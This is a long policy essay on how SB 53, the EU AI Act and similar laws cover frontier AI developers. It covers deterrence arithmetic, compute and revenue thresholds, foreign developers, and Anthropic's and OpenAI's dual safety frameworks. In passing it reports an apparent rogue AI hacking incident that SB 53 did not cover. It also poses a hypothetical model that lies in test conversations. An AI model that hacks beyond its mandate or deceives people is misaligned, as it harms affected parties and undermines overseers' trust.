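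Lawmakers can undo a deterrent by lowering either the fine or the chance of detection. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. To deter as much as before, the state would have to be ten times as likely to catch a violation. If the larger fine needed more than a 10 percent chance of detection to work, the smaller one wouldn't work even if detection were certain.

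*F* should also include what a violator could lose beyond the fine. In the EU it might have to withdraw its model, and anywhere it might lose customers and employees when the violation became public. But SB 53's fine is tiny for companies of this size, so much of the law's deterrent effect has to come from bad publicity, which matters most to developers that care about their reputations. The law might therefore work like the campaign that changed A's behavior but not B's.

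### What happens if one developer is exempt

If the law exempts B, perhaps because B is in another country or trains its models with a little less compute, A still expects a penalty of 1.5 for going fast and B expects none. A is careful, B is fast, and they get 1 and 4, as they did when critics pressed only A. A law that B can safely ignore has the same effect. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier warning that "even regulation could be too hard to enforce across the board", so that only responsible developers would restrain themselves. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, and that governments may compete to attract them with looser rules.

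An exemption does less harm if the exempt developer has little chance of getting ahead. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 only for players who joined from then on, and the last player without a helmet retired after the 1996–97 season. The rule still worked, because a handful of veterans couldn't force everyone else to take off their helmets. An exempt company that is years behind the frontier probably wouldn't affect A much either, but a single exempt company with a model nearly as good as A's would.

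### What the example leaves out

Real developers release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose that B starts out careful and then copies whatever A did in the previous round, a strategy that *To regulate or not* also considers. If A goes fast once and then returns to being careful, it gets 4 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so it does no better by cheating if the chance of another such round is at least one half. Under the same condition, it also does no better by going fast permanently.

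Two developers might therefore stay careful without any fines, as long as each could see what the other was doing. Disclosure rules like SB 53's are useful here even apart from any penalties, because they let a company check whether its rivals are cutting corners. But the threat of being copied no longer deters A if A expects to get so far ahead that B can't respond. Askell and colleagues worry about this too, because very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

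People may also respond to penalties less predictably than the formula assumes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. This private risk was somewhat like an expected penalty, yet players facing a maximum of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent.

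Their rivals' behavior mattered more. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and falling behind also tended to push them toward it. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their preregistered predictions failed, and volunteers playing a short game are very different from a company with shareholders. If the patterns hold for companies, they strengthen the case for rules that cover every developer, because one reckless developer would make the others more reckless. They also suggest that raising a fine by half might change very little.

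The example also assumes that everyone would be better off if both developers were careful, which isn't true of every technology. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes models of short races in which punishing every unsafe developer does more harm than good, because it holds back useful innovation. Supporters of common rules need a reason to think frontier AI is different, and they usually point to the possibility of mass casualties.

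### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version of the argument, common rules remove the choice. This version requires all five premises, because if any one is false, critics must still decide which companies to criticize. In the weak version, the choice remains but matters less, because the law does some of what criticism would otherwise have to do. The weak version can hold even if the law has gaps and small fines.

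Suppose the law makes each of the two developers expect a penalty of only 0.6 for going fast. Going fast is still better for both, so they do it and get 1.4 each. But its advantage is now only 0.4, so a campaign that lowers a developer's payoff from going fast by slightly more than that will change its decision. Without the law, the campaign had to lower it by more than 1. Critics can therefore win with less effort, and they may be able to move a developer that would have ignored the same campaign before.

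If critics press only A, A gives up 0.4 by becoming careful, compared with 1 without the law. B's payoff rises from 1.4 to 3.4, a gain of 2, the same as without the law. So a weak law makes selective criticism easier for critics and less harmful to the developer they criticize, but it doesn't reduce the rival's gain. Anyone who avoids criticizing Anthropic for fear of helping a less careful company should find a weak law only partly reassuring.

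Critics could also turn their attention to the regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models a population of users, developers, regulators and media. In the model, when the media report accurately on developers, developers build safe products, but regulators have no need to make an effort. When the media report accurately on regulators, regulators usually do their job and developers build safe products, except when regulation is very expensive and users still get some benefit from unsafe AI.

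The result assumes accurate reporting, but when Balabanova and colleagues let commentators decide whether to investigate, accurate reporting collapsed if the penalties for mistakes and the rewards for correct reports were small. Still, the model suggests that supporters of common rules can act without singling out a developer. For example, they can criticize a state attorney general who never investigates anyone under SB 53.

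### Before the rules take effect

Even a perfect law carries an expected penalty of zero until it is in force and someone enforces it, so until then both developers go fast. In California, 15 months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, which was fairly quick because the legislature had already debated a similar bill. In New York and Illinois, the main duties haven't begun yet. Anthropic cited the delay in Congress as a reason to support a state law, writing that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

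Critics who put off choosing which developers to criticize until there are adequate rules may have to keep waiting even after a law takes effect. In November 2026 California was still making important choices about how to implement SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover a hacking incident at OpenAI, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. By early December the state's attorney general and a state senator had introduced another bill, to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

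In the meantime, criticism of a single company sometimes works. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, give the example of OpenAI, which removed contract terms that stopped departing employees from disparaging it after Vox exposed them. They also built a model to find out when press coverage could stand in for missing regulation. A developer gains *b* when a user adopts its product and pays an extra *c* to make the product safe. Reports about the developer are correct with probability *q*. If all users follow the reports, a safe developer can expect *qb* − *c* and an unsafe one (1 − *q*)*b*, so safety pays when

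(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

If the reports are right half the time, developers have no reason to be safe. If they are right 90 percent of the time, developers benefit from being safe as long as safety costs less than 80 percent of what they gain from a user. In the full model, developers also stop being safe if good information is too expensive for users. But the reports in this model cover every developer in the same way, so it supports even-handed scrutiny more than a campaign against one company. The model also assumes that users will leave an unsafe developer, and a developer whose customers don't care about safety has little to fear from the press. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

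Someone who accepts all this might still spend most of their time on legislation, reasoning that a good law will outlast any campaign against a company. That is sensible, but they would have to decide what to say if a company released a dangerous model next month.

The prospect of common rules can even make the choice harder. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026, it turned some of its earlier unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to "strive to advance" them, but didn't promise to follow them if other developers didn't. A company in A's position has good reason to do this, because being careful alone leaves it with the worst payoff in the table. Until the industry adopts the recommendations as binding rules, critics still have to decide whether to blame Anthropic for withdrawing its promises.

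## Developers outside the laws because of thresholds or location

The argument from common rules depends on the laws covering every developer that matters. SB 53 almost certainly covers the four developers with the highest grades in the *AI Safety Index*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It probably covers only xAI among the five with the lowest grades, because the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) appear to train their models with too little computation to meet its threshold. The EU's threshold is lower and covers more of them, but the EU would struggle to enforce its rules against a company in Beijing.

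### The compute and revenue tests

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that lawmakers combined the two tests to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies. New York's law uses the same tests, and Illinois's follows the same template.

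The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25, and has no revenue test. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but it can try to show that its model is an exception.

Very few models are publicly known to exceed California's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. These numbers come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, and are probably too low. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and a separate Epoch AI count found 33 above 10^25, well over the CSIS total. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, training data or hardware, Epoch AI has to estimate the computation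 from the model's test scores.

Anthropic has no model among those three, yet it has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so the public list is a poor guide to which companies the law covers. A developer knows how much computation it used, but a critic who wants to know whether a company is breaking the law may be unable to find out whether the law applies to that company.

### Estimates for published models

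Outsiders can make a decent estimate when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The standard formula is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to improve the prediction.

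Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of California's.

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so *N* counts only those active parameters. It has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold.

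Both models date from 2024. The table adds newer ones, using their developers' figures, including those in the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was not one of the nine companies in the index.

| Model | Developer | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
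| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

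None of these models comes close to 10^26. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about ten times as much computation to reach that. These estimates use active parameters. If V4-Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters were used instead, the formula would give more than 3 × 10^26.

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is only 3 percent below the EU threshold, and the estimate leaves out everything DeepSeek did after the main training run. The omitted work includes reinforcement learning on separate models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and further training to combine their skills in one model. The AI Act counts compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek could settle the question by publishing the total, but its model card gives no figure for training compute (DeepSeek, 2026).

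Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is bigger, with 104 billion active parameters according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). At that size, the main training run would pass 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Using as much compute again on later training would still leave K3 well below California's threshold. So K3 probably counts as a systemic-risk model in Europe but falls into no special category in California.

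### Why training compute is a poor guide to danger

A developer can build a capable model with less computation of its own through distillation, which means training the model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. SB 53 counts only the computation that goes into the new model, not the computation another company used to train the model being copied. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation, but CSIS reports that lawmakers removed it. CSIS also points out that such a tier would miss small, powerful models made by other methods.

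Developers also need less computation over time to reach a given level of performance. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training methods improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2, which means roughly that the company can get the same performance with 40 percent of the computation. One improvement of that size would let a developer match an older 10^26 model with 4 × 10^25 operations. Three in a row would reduce this to 6.4 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, although more models also cross it as companies spend more on training.

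Computation used to run a model doesn't count toward either threshold. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which usually improves their results on hard problems. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with about a quarter of the computation it used for V4-Pro, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash does about as well on reasoning tasks when it gets a larger "thinking budget". Flash still knows less and does worse on the most complex tasks that require a model to act on its own, so extra thinking can't replace all of the missing training. But a malicious user who has downloaded a model can choose how long to run it, long after the law has classified it.

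Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, cite reinforcement learning and greater efficiency as reasons to doubt the EU AI Act's threshold. They also object to the definition behind it, which ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the "most advanced" models, because less advanced models can also cause widespread harm. Their examples are manipulation, discrimination and false information, but the objection applies at least as well to weapons, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

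Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and covers only models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. This excludes specialized models, such as one built solely to design proteins, no matter how much computation went into them. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

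The thresholds are still reasonable, because developers with very little computation rarely produce the most capable models, and a number that a company can calculate in advance is easier to apply than a test of dangerous abilities. But the thresholds are better at identifying companies that spend heavily than at identifying dangerous models, so critics shouldn't assume that a company is safe because it falls below one.

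### Rich developers with little revenue

California's revenue test can miss a developer at the frontier. Suppose a company rents chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. At full speed, 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $56 million. Chips in a large training run do much less useful work than that, and at an assumed 40 percent of full speed the cost would be about $140 million. Staff and failed experiments would cost more, but a startup with a few billion dollars from investors could afford all of it without selling anything.

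Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model above SB 53's threshold. If it has, it is a frontier developer under the law but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework and would face no civil penalty for failing to report a critical safety incident. It would have to publish a short transparency report when it released a model, but it plans to keep its models to itself until it has built superintelligence, so it may not release one for years.

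Lawmakers first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. By September they had raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis, so the test now covers fewer companies. Revenue is an odd way to identify companies that can afford to comply, because a startup with $3 billion in the bank can afford to write a safety framework even if its revenue falls below the threshold.

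SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape the law by putting its AI researchers in a subsidiary with no sales. Affiliates include anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, earns billions of dollars a year from rockets and satellite internet, so xAI will pass the revenue test even if Grok earns almost nothing. SpaceX's revenue arguably counted even before the acquisition, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. Epoch AI also lists two xAI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so xAI is clearly a large frontier developer.

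The same rule doesn't count the revenue of ordinary investors. If a big technology company owns a tenth of a startup but doesn't control it, the startup still counts as small under the law. The rule could matter to DeepSeek because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count alongside DeepSeek's. Alibaba's revenue is many times the revenue threshold, so only the compute threshold keeps its published models outside the law.

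### Developers in other countries

SB 53's definitions contain no geographical limit. A frontier developer is any person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reads the law as covering companies outside California if they make their models available to users in the state. This isn't explicit in the statute, and a company in Beijing could argue that California has no authority over it. That argument would be harder to make for a company that sells subscriptions to Californians than for one that only posts files on the internet. Even if the state won, it would have to collect the penalty from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

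The AI Act expressly covers foreign companies that put a model on the EU market, even if they give it away. Before doing so, they normally have to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the models pose systemic risk.

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 was available at launch through the company's app and API, and the company promised to release the full weights by July 27. Once the weights are public, an American cloud company can host K3 and sell access to it, so a customer in San Francisco can use the model without any contact with Moonshot.

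Under SB 53, making a model available for others to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a transparency report. A cloud company that hosts the model doesn't have to publish one, because it didn't train the model. A company that fine-tunes the model with a modest amount of computation doesn't have to either, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, more computation than the threshold. If the original developer is outside the state's reach, or its model is below the threshold, no one has to report the model's risks to Californians.

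European rules deal with this somewhat better. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when a developer uploads a model's weights to a public repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use of the model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market takes over the provider's duties. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. So some company is usually responsible for a model on the European market, though that company may be based outside the EU, in Hangzhou for example, and may ignore the Commission.

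Under the AI Act, the duties of the three best-known Chinese developers largely depend on whether their models exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Moonshot probably owes the full set of systemic-risk duties for K3, including evaluation and mitigation. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is very close to the threshold. If the model is below it, DeepSeek's permissive MIT license exempts the company from most of the documentation duties, and it mainly needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If the model is above it, DeepSeek owes the same duties as Moonshot. Alibaba's published Qwen3 model is well below the threshold, but the company has kept some of its strongest models closed and hasn't disclosed enough about them for a good estimate.

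DeepSeek seems to have had European rules in mind when it wrote the model card for V4. The card doesn't mention EU law, but its headings, such as "model dependencies" and "technical means for model integration", closely match those of the EU Code of Practice's standard documentation form. This is weak evidence of compliance, since filling in a form is much easier than mitigating systemic risk, but it suggests that a Chinese developer may pay some attention to a foreign regulator.

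These companies also face rules at home. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. A related national standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A Chinese chatbot company therefore needs more official approval before launch than an American one. But the measures set no compute threshold, do not require companies to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, and exempt those that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. The government has also issued voluntary guidance that covers weapons and loss of control.

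Other countries do little to fill the gap. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. They report that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both below the 10^26 threshold at the end of July 2026. Mistral, which had the lowest grade in the index, is therefore not covered by SB 53, but it is subject to EU law.

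### How much the gaps matter

Supporters of the frontier AI laws can reply that the excluded developers are behind the leaders. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models of the time. If most of the danger comes from whichever company is ahead, it makes sense to regulate the leaders first. The lag also gives everyone else time to prepare. If a covered developer finds that its new model can break into widely used software, engineers have a few months to fix the software before an open-weight model can break into it too.

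But three to six months is a short time, and the gap may be narrower for some models. Moonshot said K3's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Developers benefit from such comparisons, and a model can do well on public tests but be less useful in practice. Even so, if a dangerous ability appears at the frontier in January, an excluded developer might release an open model with that ability by July. No one can take back weights that others have downloaded, and anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards.

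Because of this lag, critics can leave an excluded developer alone while its models are clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe. They should start paying attention once a covered developer reports that its model has crossed a danger threshold, because the excluded developers will probably get there soon. SB 53 can give critics this early warning by requiring large developers to summarize their risk assessments in their transparency reports, even if some of their internal testing goes unreported.

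Lawmakers can also change the thresholds. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and send the legislature its recommendations, the first by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department could also recommend a better revenue test, because its instructions call for a definition that covers "well-resourced" developers, and a company can be well resourced because of its investors. A test that counted spending on computation or money raised would cover a rich startup with no sales.

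However, the department can only recommend changes. The California State Assembly analysis says amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Another discarded draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The instructions also focus on models "at the frontier", so if the leading companies start training with 10^27 operations, the department could reasonably recommend a higher threshold. That would exclude more developers, including some whose models are more dangerous than anything available today. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors a limited law but says its value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier" as new companies enter the market.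 The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

The Commission has more freedom. It can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can consider the model's abilities and number of users as well as its training. It can also amend the threshold without a new act. If DeepSeek argued that V4-Pro fell 1 percent short, the Commission could designate the model anyway. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computation for such models in the previous twelve months. This would cover a company that ran hundreds of expensive experiments to produce one cheap model, but the bill is far from passing.

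Until one of these changes happens, critics still have to decide what to do about developers below the threshold. They can campaign for a test based on capability or spending, which wouldn't single out any developer. But if one of these developers releases a dangerous model in the meantime, it won't have broken SB 53, so critics can't leave the matter to California's attorney general.

Regulators have some power over foreign developers that want access to their markets. The EU, for example, can fine a company or restrict its model, which gives a developer that wants European customers a reason to comply. It is less clear whether compliance in Europe improves a model elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that it won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. They also describe the opposing argument that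 the Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for a measure such as removing dangerous biology from the training data than for a filter on a chat service, which a company can easily switch off outside Europe.

This kind of leverage works only on companies that have something to lose. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and would suffer if it lost access. A ban has a more limited effect on DeepSeek, which gives its weights away. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) reports that K3 set off a debate in the United States over whether to ban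 Chinese open-weight models, which were becoming more popular abroad. A ban would be an odd way to defend the argument from common rules, because it would single out developers by nationality. It would also remove their main commercial reason to meet American standards.

Critics can also press the companies that host these models. An American cloud company has a reputation to protect in the United States, and a critic could ask why it sells access to a model whose developer has published no serious assessment of its risks. This may work better than writing to DeepSeek, which didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. But the criticism would still be selective, because the critic would have to choose which hosts and models to start with.

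Exemptions also protect small firms, which is the best reason to have them. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company with ten employees and a modest chatbot shouldn't have to assess whether its product could help build a nuclear weapon. Requiring this of every startup would give large companies an advantage, because they can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue. Brookings notes a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a small increase in size brings a large increase in duties. A developer near a threshold might stay under it by ending a training run slightly early or choosing a lower estimate of its computation. Duties that increased gradually with size would reduce the incentive to do this.

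Critics can ignore most exempt companies and lose almost nothing, because those companies' models can do little that older, freely available models can't. That reasoning doesn't apply to a startup with billions of dollars, or to Moonshot, whose model may rival those of companies the law covers. To identify the exempt companies that deserve attention, critics will have to look at what their models can do, since revenue and training compute aren't enough to tell.

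## Why one law can bind covered developers unequally

SB 53 almost certainly covers all five of the American-owned developers in the index, and some of its rules apply to them equally. But its central duty is to follow a safety framework, and each company writes its own. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. If those grades are roughly right, this duty requires much more of some companies than of others.

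A law of this kind also gives careful developers a reason to promise less. That is a more serious problem for the argument from common rules than binding laggards less strictly for a while, which would be tolerable on its own.

### How a detailed promise creates more liability

Suppose company A promises not to release a model that lies in more than 30 percent of its test conversations, while company B promises to "take honesty into account as appropriate". Each then releases a model that lies in 40 percent of its test conversations. A has broken its framework and could owe California up to $1 million, but nobody could prove that B broke its promise, because that promise sets no limit.

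Liability also grows with the number of promises. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of breaking any given promise in a year, through haste, error or a dispute about wording, and that each breach is independent of the others. If it has made *n* promises that an outsider could check, the chance that it breaks at least one is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If a company has a 5 percent chance of breaking each promise in a year, independently of the others, its chance of breaking at least one is about 10 percent with two promises and about 64 percent with twenty. The company with twenty promises keeps nineteen in an average year and is probably the safer of the two, but it is more than six times as likely to break the law. Its lawyers can easily reduce this risk by moving eighteen of the promises into a document that the law doesn't enforce.

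Better enforcement can make this worse. When Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, a company will be more likely to get caught breaking a promise, so specific promises will become riskier to make while vague statements still carry no risk. A rule against weakening a framework would similarly lead companies to write weaker ones to begin with. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, suggests that public criticism can have the same effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had thought of later changes as dishonorable, as many critics do.

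A $1 million fine may seem too small to make a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars reword anything. If the fine is trivial and liability still scares companies into vagueness, they must fear something else. They might fear a lawsuit that could force them to hand over internal documents, or a finding that they broke a safety law, which would make headlines and worry their customers. Either would do the most damage to a company that sells itself as the careful one.

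Companies can't be completely vague, because the state laws list the subjects a framework must address. New York also requires detail, which should give regulators a better basis for rejecting a framework that says almost nothing, though a company can still describe a lax practice in detail.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would meet the requirements of SB 53 and other laws. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went further than the law.

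The compliance framework covers a broader range of risks than the voluntary policy. It has tiers for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy leaves out, and its numerical threshold for harm is close to California's. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" only for much larger disasters, such as threats to human existence.

The compliance framework has less detail on what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model. Gallagher, whose organization tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, writes that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Future of Life Institute describes it slightly more favorably, as linking each tier to a safety argument that Anthropic must make. But Anthropic judges its own argument, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable "depends on the scale and probability of harm". California's attorney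 general would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise like that.

Gallagher concludes that Anthropic treated binding legislation "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments". This is plausible, but Anthropic did not mention liability when it announced the framework, and it might have had an innocent reason for keeping two documents. California and the EU define severe risk differently from Anthropic, so the company might reasonably want one document in the regulators' terms and another in its own. The voluntary policy may also have legal consequences. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it was following the policy, the attorney general could argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

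Two months later, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the redesign.

One problem was that Anthropic's tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it couldn't persuade them with evidence that it found inconclusive.

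Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the missing safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

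Karnofsky's main reason was that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its models. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A legal penalty could have the same effect, because under SB 53 companies assess their own models, and the more a company stands to lose from a finding, the more it will want to avoid making it.

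SB 53 isn't to blame for the loss of the pause commitment. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and the commitment was in the voluntary policy. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the commitment had been in the legal framework. In December Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon their safety practices "quietly", and it made this change openly.

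In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead with a model, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps choose its directors must approve. Karnofsky admits nothing in the policy's text forces the reports or roadmaps to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' documents and press the worse ones to improve, so his approach depends on people willing to criticize particular companies.

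GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. This seems right. A pause promise that a company intends to drop when it matters falsely reassures the public, but Anthropic's rivals now have a lower standard to match.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

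OpenAI has made a similar division. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it must write under the EU's Code of Practice. It accompanies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law.

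The new document sets some of the same thresholds as the old one. The second of its three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeats almost word for word the test for a "High" rating in the Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic's legal framework, the new document adds harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to that subject "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it.

The two documents differ in what follows when a model crosses a threshold. The Preparedness Framework ties its thresholds to particular kinds of safeguards, including some against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend), and it can require a halt to development. In the legal framework, OpenAI commits to apply "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This does restrict releases, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It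 also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and says it "may" consult outside experts. To prove a violation, the attorney general would more or less have to show that OpenAI deployed a model it had considered too risky.

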